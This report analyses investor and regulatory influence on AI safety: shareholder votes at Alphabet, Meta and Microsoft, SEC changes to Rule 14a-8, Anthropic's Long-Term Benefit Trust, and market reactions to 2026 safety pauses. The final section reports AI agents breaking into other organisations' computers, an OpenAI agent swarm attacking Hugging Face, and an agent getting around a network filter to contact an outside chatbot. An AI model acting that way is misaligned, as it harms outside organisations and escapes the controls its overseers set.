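### Support without the founders' votes

Page and Brin held 52.9% of Alphabet's votes at the time of the 2026 meeting, and Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's. The formula for independent support gives almost the same result for the data-sourcing proposal at both companies:

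- Alphabet: 12.3 ÷ (100 − 52.9) = 26%
- Meta: 10.2 ÷ (100 − 60.8) = 26%

Both figures are too low because many outside shares were not voted. *Meta AGM Results* instead subtracts Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes from the votes cast, which puts outside support at 32.9%. The gap between 26% and 33% implies that about three in ten of Meta's outside votes were not cast.

For Alphabet, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates 37.6% by removing all the ten-vote Class B shares, including some that belong to people other than the founders. Removing only Page's and Brin's votes from those cast gives about 31%. The same ballot therefore gives three figures, 26%, 31% and 38%.

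The table applies both methods to the 2026 proposals. The last column removes all Class B shares at Alphabet but only Zuckerberg's at Meta.

| Request | Published result | Simple formula | Insiders removed from votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: data sourcing | 12.3% | 26% | 38% |
| Alphabet: misinformation | 9.3% | 20% | 29% |
| Alphabet: climate effects of data centres | 7.4% | 16% | 23% |
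| Alphabet: audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7% | 8% | 11% |
| Alphabet: water use | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
| Meta: data sourcing | 10.2% | 26% | 33% |
| Meta: climate effects of data centres | 6.9% | 18% | 22% |
| Meta: data protection and chatbots | 6.6% | 17% | 21% |

With the founders' votes counted, the climate proposal had far more support at Amazon than at Alphabet or Meta. Without them, support was 23% at Alphabet and 22% at Meta, slightly above Amazon's 18.4%. A raw average across the three companies is therefore a poor guide to investor opinion, because it falls when proponents file more proposals at Alphabet and Meta and fewer at Amazon, even if no investor changes their mind.

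None of the AI proposals won a majority of outside votes on any of these counts. Outside shareholders were willing to defy the boards on other matters, giving 85% of their votes at Meta and 96% at Alphabet to proposals for one vote per share.

### Why the average fell

Following the same request over time is the best way to tell a change in opinion from a change in the proposals. Six AI requests went to a vote at least twice in the same or similar form.

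| Request | Earlier vote | Later vote |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: data sourcing | 36.2% (December 2024) | 13.4% (December 2025) |
| Alphabet: misinformation | 17% (2024) | 9.3% (2026) |
| Alphabet: audit committee's role in AI | 7.4% (2024) | 3.7% (2026) |
| Amazon: climate effects of data centres | 20.1% (2025) | 18.4% (2026) |
| Alphabet: data sourcing | 12.4% (2025) | 12.3% (2026) |
| Meta: data sourcing | 9.9% (2025) | 10.2% (2026) |

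Requests that shareholders first considered in 2024 later lost between 45% and 63% of their support, while support for those first considered in 2025 hardly changed. Shareholder opinion seems to have shifted once, probably around the start of 2025, and then settled.

Microsoft is the clearest case. Two successive proposals there made their request in nearly the same words, but support fell by almost two-thirds, to the 13.36% that Microsoft reported for the second. PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* gives the first proposal's wording and result, and PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* gives the second's wording. No founder controls Microsoft, so the way insiders are counted doesn't explain the fall.

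#### A different mix of proposals

Average support for all AI proposals fell by 2.2 points between 2025 and 2026, mostly because the 2026 proposals included new requests that were unpopular. Average support for the three requests that Glass Lewis reports for both years fell by only half a point, from 14.1% to 13.6%.

One such proposal can lower an average sharply. In 2025 Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report about discrimination in generative AI, which received about 0.5% support, according to vote counts on Equibles. The data-sourcing proposal at the same meeting received 12.4%, so the average for the two was 6.4%.

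Proposals from conservative filers contributed to the fall in support. At technology companies, social proposals from opponents of ESG averaged 2% support in 2026, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights*. A request for a report on censorship in generative AI won 0.69% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2025. But a conservative filer also wrote the AI proposal with the most outside support at Alphabet and Meta, so investors evidently consider the request as well as the filer. That proposal concerned data sourcing, which raises commercial worries about copyright and privacy lawsuits that investors of any politics can share.

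#### More prescriptive requests

Mishra thinks support for environmental and social proposals in general fell partly because more of them were prescriptive. This fits the audit committee and workers' council proposals, but not those on data sourcing and misinformation, where the filers asked for a report and support still fell sharply after 2024.

#### Better disclosure by companies

Investors have less reason to request a report when the company already publishes most of what it would contain. Mishra also mentions this, and it may account for part of the fall in support for the audit committee proposal, since Alphabet created a new committee between the two votes. But disclosure usually improves gradually, so if it were driving the decline, support should have kept slipping in 2026. Support for the data-sourcing request stayed where it was at both Alphabet and Meta.

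#### Fund managers and proxy advisers

Mishra also reports that some investors pulled back from proposals they used to support, because they had either reconsidered the merits or feared a political backlash. The timing is roughly consistent with fear of a backlash. The states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and average support for all environmental and social proposals fell from 15.5% in 2024 to 10.6% in 2025.

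A few large holders switching from support to opposition could explain the fall in support for the misinformation report. BlackRock had 2.5% of all Alphabet's votes in 2026, or about 2.9% of those cast. If a holder of that size switches from supporting a proposal to opposing it, the published result drops by nearly 3 points. Three such switches would more than account for the fall. Only the funds' own voting records, which they publish after each season, could confirm that this happened.

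A change in a proxy adviser's recommendation could have a similar effect. Cooley found that social proposals averaged 34% support in 2026 when ISS backed them and 10% when it opposed them. Support for Microsoft's data-sourcing proposal fell by 23 points, close to that 24-point gap. Cooley warns that the figures show correlation rather than cause, since ISS and the funds may dislike the same proposals. ISS's move to case-by-case judgement on human rights and similar subjects can't explain the Microsoft result, because it applied only from 2026, after the Microsoft vote.

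If large funds did retreat, they did so only on some issues. Support for one share, one vote at Alphabet rose slightly, from 30.6% to 31.1%, and support for climate proposals across the market recovered from 12.1% in 2025 to 18.2% in 2026.

#### Enthusiasm for AI

Investors may also have become less willing to challenge companies that were profiting from AI. Alphabet's net income rose 32% in 2025, and the company raised its capital spending by 74% to $91.4bn, much of it to build data centres. Investors who bought the shares for that growth might see any shareholder proposal about AI as a nuisance.

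The votes offer little evidence for this explanation. At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, two proposals about human rights and the company's technology each won more than a quarter of the vote, twice as much as the data-sourcing proposal. GeekWire notes that the two proposals followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products. Investors were also enthusiastic about AI in 2024, yet over a third of Microsoft's voting shareholders backed the data-sourcing proposal that year.

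On this evidence, the most likely cause of the first and larger fall is a change of policy at large funds or proxy advisers, and the most likely cause of the second is the mix of proposals. If so, neither fall is much evidence of how investors view safety. However, the evidence for the timing of the first fall comes mainly from Microsoft, and the company's new disclosures could have affected its result.

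### How the SEC stopped refereeing

The SEC began to withdraw in February 2025 with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. The bulletin made proposals easier to exclude by having staff return to considering whether an issue was significant for the particular company. By Mishra's counts, companies then omitted 111 of the 482 environmental and social proposals filed by mid-2025, or 23%.

This may be one reason AI proposals became concentrated at technology companies. It's easier to argue that AI is significant for Alphabet than for a restaurant chain. By Glass Lewis's count, Walmart and the power company Southern were the only companies outside technology and related businesses with AI proposals on their ballots in 2026.

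On 17 November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that, for the 2026 season, they would answer only no-action requests that claimed a proposal was improper under state law, citing a long government shutdown and a backlog of other filings. For other requests, a company could state without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, and the staff would send a letter saying they did not object, without checking the company's basis.

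The staff ended even that on 14 August 2026, along with the letters of no objection. In *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, Keel, May and colleagues think the August change matters less than it seems, because the letters had been a formality. Companies must still file their reasons with the SEC, but nobody there will say whether they are sound.

A shareholder who disagrees with an exclusion now has to sue. Shareholders brought six such cases during the 2026 season, after about 50 years with almost none, according to A&O Shearman. Three settled, one went in the shareholder's favor, and two went largely in the companies' favor, though one of those two was still pending. In one settlement, AT&T agreed to print a proposal from New York pension funds on workforce diversity.

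Suing is more practical for pension funds than for small religious orders. In 2019 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood got a vote on their Rekognition proposal because SEC staff rejected Amazon's arguments for excluding it. Under the new arrangement, Amazon could have left the proposal out, and the sisters would have had to sue to get a vote.

The staff's rulings may have affected how many shareholder proposals reached a vote at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, proponents withdrew three, and Amazon had to include the other four on its ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Chance could explain some of the difference. If each proposal had the same one-in-three chance of reaching a vote as in 2025, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the seven did.

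Most companies did not take advantage in this way. A&O Shearman found no sign of unusually aggressive exclusions, and the share of all submitted proposals that went to a vote rose from 60% to 63.5%. Alphabet tried to exclude one proposal in 2026, and Meta did not try to exclude any.

The larger effect was probably on what shareholders filed. Mishra's count of environmental and social filings fell from 605 by mid-2024 to 275 by mid-2026. Some proponents moved to governance topics, which companies find harder to exclude. Others may have preferred private talks, although their bargaining position had weakened. Withdrawals, which usually follow a deal, fell from 132 to 54. Mishra suggests that companies saw less need to negotiate over proposals they expected to get few votes.

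### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

The SEC formally proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8 on 16 September 2026. Its main argument, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), is that the rule exceeds the agency's authority under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has argued since 2008 that the rule intrudes on state laws governing how companies and shareholders deal with each other. In July 2026 he urged companies and investors not to let people with "fringe interests" use the process as a weapon, ESG Dive reported.

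The agency adds that shareholder proposals cost companies money and mostly fail to win a majority. Failure to win a majority proves little at Alphabet and Meta, because the founders can defeat any proposal. The argument is stronger against the 2026 AI proposals, since none of them won a majority of outside shareholders' votes either. However, proponents often hope only for a large minority.

*Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points for opponents of the change, criticises the SEC's economic analysis. The agency estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6m a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of keeping it. McRitchie cites research in which passing a governance proposal is associated with an abnormal return of 1.3%. This is reasonable evidence for proposals on subjects such as board elections, but very weak evidence for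 AI proposals, none of which came near to passing in 2026.

At the start of December 2026, Rule 14a-8 was still in force. The public comment period on the proposal to rescind it had closed on 20 November, and the commissioners had not held a final vote. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), BCLP expects them to approve the proposal, perhaps with adjustments, because Republicans appointed all of them. Opponents would probably sue. McRitchie warns that the vote could come before the 2027 proxy season, while A&O Shearman thinks a final rule is unlikely to affect that season.

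### What state law would offer instead

Without Rule 14a-8, state law and each company's charter and bylaws would determine what shareholders can propose. A shareholder could often still raise a proposal at the annual meeting. Mondaq's *The SEC’s Rule 14a-8 And Proxy Proposals* (2026) explains that companies would no longer have a federal duty to print qualifying proposals in the proxy materials they pay for.

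Proponents who wanted votes would have to send out their own proxy materials at their own expense. They would also have to meet the deadlines and other conditions in the company's advance-notice bylaws, which boards can often change without asking shareholders. The SEC expects a "bumpy" transition while states and companies work out new arrangements.

A related change would make these campaigns harder to win. Currently, a proponent who gives timely notice and sends materials to enough shareholders can stop managers from using other shareholders' proxies to vote on the proposal. The SEC wants to let managers vote each of those proxies unless the shareholder who gave it ticks a box to prevent this.

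Suppose shareholders with 60% of a company's votes return its proxy card but mark a choice on a proposal for only a sixth of those votes. Managers could then cast the unmarked votes, 50% of all the company's votes, against the proposal. It would fail, and the published total would be almost useless as a measure of what investors think of AI.

The SEC has separately proposed to end the filing of notices of exempt solicitation, public letters in which investors urge other shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their proxies. Supporters of AI proposals use these letters to answer a company's board at greater length than the ballot allows.

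Commenters have told the SEC that shareholders who lose access to the ballot may sue more often (Corso, 2026, *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits*). Shareholders could also vote against directors. Alphabet's chair of governance, John Hennessy, won 85% of the vote in 2026, but only about 54% excluding the Class B shares. But a vote against a director is a much vaguer message than a proposal, because it could be about pay, share classes or AI.

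### Microsoft's ballot in December 2026

According to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026), Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 whatever the SEC does. This gives its shareholders some protection during the transition but doesn't bind any other company.

Low support can keep proposals off the ballot even while Rule 14a-8 remains in force. A subject that shareholders have voted on twice needs 15% support to be sure of returning. Proposals on data sourcing fell short of that at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, so all three companies could leave the subject off their next ballots. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says that the Alphabet proposal can return in 2027, but misstates the thresholds.

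The data-sourcing proposal is not on the ballot for Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December 2026. *Microsoft Aktie* lists four shareholder proposals, all opposed by the board, on climate disclosure, human rights checks, data operations in conflict regions, and separating the roles of chair and chief executive.

The human rights proposal is the most relevant to AI. It asks Microsoft to report on how well the company detects customers, including armed forces, that use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war. A similar proposal won 26% of the vote in 2025. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that this year's filers hold more than $300m of Microsoft's shares, up from $80m. It also quotes a co-filer's claim that 56% of non-insiders backed a human rights assessment at the data analysis company Palantir. The Microsoft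 proposal again asks for a report, although an honest one might give the company reason to refuse some contracts.

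## What private investors accepted at Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Shareholders of Alphabet or Microsoft can ask for a report on AI, but investors in a private company can refuse to invest until they accept the terms. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it raised all its money privately until its stock market listing in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the contracts for its 2021 Series A funding round already provided for a committee that would choose some of the directors. Later investors could therefore know that people without a financial stake would share control of the company.

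### How the Trust chose directors

Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic thought that letting directors weigh this purpose against profit wasn't enough, because normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

In 2023 Anthropic turned the planned committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special class of shares, Class T. These shares have almost no financial value, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised.

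In November 2024, the trustees gained the right to choose a third director, and therefore a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post based on the company's charter. Anthropic had planned for them to elect their first director in September 2023, but it did not announce their choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who included Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though the company can withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

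Investors kept some influence under this design. Those who bought shares in the Series C round of 2023 or later together elect one director. Anthropic also said it didn't expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to focus mainly on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders tested a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. An investor who thought such events unlikely or distant could see the Trust as a minor concession.

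### How stockholders could overrule the Trust

Stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the Trust's independence without knowing how large the majority had to be.

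Part of the answer later appeared in the charter, which let stockholders approve a change either group by group or in a single combined vote. The requirements for approval rose in November 2025.

| Way to approve a change | Until November 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Group by group: founders' voting shares | Majority | 75% |
| Group by group: Series A shares | Majority | 50% |
| Group by group: other investors' voting shares | Majority | 75% |
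| Everyone together | 75% | 85% |

Amending these provisions of the charter also requires approval from at least 75% of the board, or four of the five directors. Once the trustees have chosen three of the directors, at least two of those three must agree before these provisions can be weakened.

Outside investors probably couldn't have dismantled the Trust on their own. The founders could block the group-by-group route, and also the single vote if they held more than 15% of the votes. With the founders' help it would have been easier, especially because non-voting shares don't count. For example, if 30% of Anthropic's shares carried no votes, holders of 59.5% of all the shares (85% of the remaining 70%) could approve a change.

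*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* argues that there is a bigger weakness in the Trust Agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published at the time. The agreement allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough, to enforce the Trust's terms. According to the post, they could use this power to subvert the Trust. Someone needs the power because the Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a negligent trustee, but investors are a strange choice because the Trust is meant to resist them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the listing further strengthened the founders' position, and they and the employees together could then overrule the Trust.

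### What Amazon and Google got for their money

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, accepted shares without votes. Amazon invested $4bn in 2023 and 2024 through notes that convert into non-voting shares, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decision *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). In return, it got the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. UKTN's *CMA says Amazon's Anthropic deal does not merit further investigation* (2024) adds that Anthropic must notify Amazon first if control of the company is about to change. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the private-share trading firm Augment, puts Amazon's total commitment by 2026 at up to $33bn, some of it dependent on milestones.

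Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 and could own no more than 15%, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Like Amazon, it could consult managers on important matters.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether consultation rights gave Google or Amazon "material influence" over Anthropic. It decided that Google did not have such influence. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that other investors had the same or similar rights and might have different interests. The CMA read many internal documents and found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests. Most of the contact between the two companies was technical. The CMA did not decide the question for Amazon because Anthropic's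 UK business was too small to give it jurisdiction.

Giving up votes also benefited Amazon and Google. A large voting stake in a competitor would have raised the risk of trouble with competition authorities. Both companies were selling Anthropic computing power and offering its models to their own cloud customers, so they could profit from its growth without controlling it. Microsoft and Nvidia had similar reasons to invest. In November 2025 they announced plans to invest up to $15bn, after Anthropic had promised to spend $30bn on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. The terms these companies accepted are therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the Trust.

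### Did investors pay less for weaker control?

Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, and throughout that period the trustees had the right to choose a majority of the board. The table compares four funding rounds with the company's run rate, which is its latest revenue projected over a full year. Forbes Ukraine's *Anthropic підняла оцінку до $183 млрд після інвестраунду на $13 млрд* covers the two rounds of 2025. *Anthropic*, Rolfes's (2026) analysis for the data firm PitchBook, gives the run rates for 2026.

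| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Run rate at about that time | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | $2bn | 31 |
| September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | $5bn | 37 |
| February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | $47bn | 20.5 |

The ratio of Anthropic's valuation to its revenue fell after November 2025, when the Trust became harder to overrule. The drop could reflect a governance discount, but this ratio usually falls as a company gets bigger, because it can't keep tripling in size. Anthropic's run rate grew by more than half between April and late May 2026 alone.

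Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't show that investors discounted Anthropic for its governance. Rolfes estimates that investors valued OpenAI at 26 to 34 times its revenue run rate, compared with 20.5 for Anthropic. If governance explained the whole gap, Anthropic's structure would have cost it at least a fifth of its value. But OpenAI has a nonprofit that can stop releases, so it isn't an example of a company without such constraints. The two companies' revenue figures aren't comparable either. Anthropic counts everything that customers spend on its models through cloud companies, including the part those companies keep. When Rolfes removes that part, along with revenue from Amazon and Google themselves, Anthropic's multiple rises to between 28 and 39, and the apparent discount disappears.

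A small discount would be almost impossible to detect. If investors saw a 5% chance that the trustees would one day block a product, and thought this would reduce the company's value by 20%, they should pay 1% less, or about $10bn at the May valuation. Rolfes' main estimate of Anthropic's value runs from $550bn to $875bn, depending mostly on profit margins and 2030 revenue. Governance counts for a fifth of his separate quality score, so if the prospectus cut Anthropic's governance mark from 8 to 5.5, as he thought it might, its overall score of 8.2 would fall by only half a point.

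A better test would compare the prices of voting and non-voting shares sold at the same time. Google bought non-voting shares directly, but the CMA removed the amounts Google paid from the published decision. This test would still measure the value of a vote, which is only loosely related to the cost of the Trust.

Investors in the later rounds seem to have paid mainly for growth. Fortune (2026) reported that demand for the May round was so intense that it raised concerns about people exploiting the rush with financial trickery. Competition to buy shares from existing holders was "rabid". Part of the $65bn is weaker evidence of demand, because cloud companies had already promised $15bn of it, according to Augment. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also took part, and they had commercial reasons to want Anthropic to expand. The strong demand shows that the Trust didn't make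 Anthropic hard to fund, but investors might have paid slightly more without it, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested some buyers of the listed stock might.

### Safe Superintelligence, a company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence asked its investors to accept no revenue, at least for some years. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They said this plan would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

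Safe Superintelligence raised about $1bn in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5bn, from investors including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. In April 2025 it reportedly raised another $2bn at a $32bn valuation, in a round led by Greenoaks that included Alphabet and Nvidia. Gross said after the first round that the company wanted backers who supported its mission and would accept a couple of years of research before it brought a product to market. In June 2026 Rolfes still listed it at $32bn with no revenue, and gave it 2.3 out of 10 for the quality of its business.

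These investors accepted a promise that most companies could never make, but it's less clear that they were paying for safety. At a $32bn valuation, an investor who gave Safe Superintelligence a 5% chance of success would break even on average if success made it worth $640bn (32 ÷ 0.05), ignoring the years of waiting and any new shares it issued. Anthropic and OpenAI were both worth more than that by mid-2026. Sutskever's reputation as a researcher could therefore justify the bet even for someone who didn't care about safety.

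Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose from $5bn to $32bn in seven months. Its safety promise didn't change in that time, so the promise can't explain the increase. Investors may have been responding to news of its research or to general enthusiasm for AI.

Safe Superintelligence gave up revenue it might have earned from early products, but it had no customers to lose and was not holding back a model. Its investors' willingness to wait does not by itself show that they would accept restraint for the sake of safety, since biotechnology investors also often wait years for a drug that may never reach the market. A harder test would come if the company built something valuable that Sutskever considered unsafe, and its investors had to decide whether to support withholding it.

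### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company couldn't provide those safeguards, and it turned some of the safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would take the lead. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, mostly agreed. It pointed out that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company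 wouldn't keep. It also warned that many other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's.

Kaplan's explanation was about competitors, so it is unclear what role investors played. Investors had a director on the board, and Amazon and Google could raise significant business issues with managers in private. A request made that way might never become public.

Most owners had a financial reason to welcome the change. As the earlier example of a delayed model showed, investors who own only one company rarely gain from a pause if its customers can leave for a rival. Google, however, was one of the rivals. Suppose a pause had cost Anthropic $100bn in value and half of that had gone to Google's own AI business. Google would have lost $14bn on a 14% stake and gained $50bn. It might therefore have been happy for Anthropic to keep the pledge, for reasons unrelated to safety.

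The valuations are also inconclusive. If the old pledge had seriously worried investors, the ratio of Anthropic's valuation to its revenue should have risen once the pledge was gone. Instead, the ratio fell from 27 to 20.5 times run-rate revenue between the February and May rounds. But the dispute with the Pentagon became public and serious within days of the change, so nobody can separate the effects of the two events.

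### The refusal at the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer case of restraint, because the company refused terms that a customer wanted. In mid-2025 it won a contract worth about $200m to bring Claude into Pentagon systems, including classified networks, according to Outlook Business' *US Tech Industry Pushes Back on Pentagon Move Targeting Anthropic*. The Pentagon then demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic wanted explicit exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal.

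A court later released emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, the emails confirm that the argument was about these limits rather than about access to the models.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon later did so. OpenAI signed its own classified deal the same day as Trump's order, which it said also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

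#### What investors said in public

Anthropic's investors said little publicly at first. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, published a letter expressing concern that the government might use a supply-chain designation to settle a procurement dispute. The letter didn't name Anthropic, and it objected to the punishment without defending limits on military AI. OpenAI, a competitor with no money in Anthropic, went further. Connie LaRossa, one of its national security staff, said at a public event that OpenAI was working to have the designation removed.

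Amodei told investors on 3 March that Anthropic would keep looking for a solution with the Pentagon. He had already said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request.

#### What unnamed sources said

Everything else known about the investors' views that week comes from anonymous sources. Seven of them told Reuters that investors had repeated their support for Anthropic but wanted it to reach a settlement. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in touch with Anthropic's executives, and some investors were contacting people they knew in the Trump administration. Investors feared that a long dispute could devastate the business, according to Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say*.

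Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026) reports that some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials. One person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem." But some also thought he couldn't be seen to give in, as that would alienate employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. On this account, the complaints were about how Amodei had handled the Pentagon, and investors had a commercial reason to let him keep the limits.

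Amazon's position was more awkward. Citing two people briefed on a recent meeting between Hegseth and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that the two men discussed Anthropic and Jassy declined to take its side. Amazon had billions of dollars in Anthropic, which was also the largest user of its Trainium AI chips. But Amazon also supplied the cloud service through which Anthropic handled classified work, so it had its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect. Other interests often give a diversified fund more reason to favour restraint, but they don't do so for every investor.

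The investors' silence is hard to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the situation, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. An investor could have stayed quiet for either reason, whether they admired the refusal or thought it foolish.

#### How much revenue was at stake

The Pentagon contract was small. Even if Anthropic had earned the whole $200m in one year, it would have been about 1% of the company's run rate, which had reached $19bn by early March. The danger came from the supply-chain designation, which Hegseth claimed would force every government contractor to stop using Claude in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority over work outside defence contracts.

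Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $15bn a year at that run rate. If, hypothetically, customers providing a tenth of that revenue had left, Anthropic would have lost $1.5bn a year, more than seven times the value of the contract. Some investors also worried that companies with no defence work would avoid Anthropic for fear of conflict with the administration. These risks help explain why they concentrated on preventing the designation and apparently cared much less about saving the contract.

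The refusal also attracted customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. Consumers bring in much less of Anthropic's revenue than businesses do, so consumer demand can explain only some of the company's growth that spring. Its revenue run rate rose from $19bn in early March to $30bn in April and $47bn in late May. Any business Anthropic lost because of the designation was small compared with what it gained elsewhere.

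#### How later funding went

Less than three months after Trump's order, Anthropic raised $65bn at more than twice its February valuation, from investors who knew that the dispute was unresolved. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation, with one judge dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

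The May round shows that investors will still fund a company that has refused a powerful customer on principle, at least when its revenue has more than tripled since the previous round. There is no visible sign that the refusal raised or lowered the price. The ratio of Anthropic's valuation to its revenue run rate fell by about a quarter between February and May, but it had fallen by about the same proportion between September and February, before the dispute became serious.

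Private funding rounds are also a poor way to detect disapproval. Investors who disliked the refusal could stay out of the round, but it's very hard to bet against a private company's shares. If enough others wanted to buy, the doubters would have had little effect on the price.

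## Safety pauses and market reactions, July to October 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held back training work and product launches. OpenAI and Anthropic did so after their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with little human direction. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded at the time, but many of their suppliers, competitors and investors were.

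### What each company gave up

OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing reinforcement learning meant for products for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this kind of training, a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

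In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after publishing this, so the pause didn't delay every product.

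OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping most work in which its most capable models used tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that an agent had got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set in internal tests.

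The table lists these events alongside Amodei's call for slower development, OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026, and Meta's delay of its Muse model. Mark Zuckerberg discussed the delay on 15 September, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

| Date | Event | What the company gave up | What markets did | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
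| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | Two weeks of product training, and time on its largest run | Nvidia fell 4.6% in the week to 21 August | Report of Anthropic's rapid revenue growth |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its pause | Several weeks of riskier training | Anthropic had no listed shares | New Claude model the next day |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | Nothing immediately | On 14 September, chip stocks fell 5.9% and software stocks rose 3.3% | Dearer oil, high bond yields, an expected interest rate rise |
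| 12 September | OpenAI rules out a listing in 2026 | Earlier access to public investors' money | SoftBank fell 10.7% on 14 September | Amodei's essay |
| 15 September | Zuckerberg says Meta delayed Muse | An earlier launch | Meta rose 11% on 21 September | Meta's Muse assistant topped the App Store |
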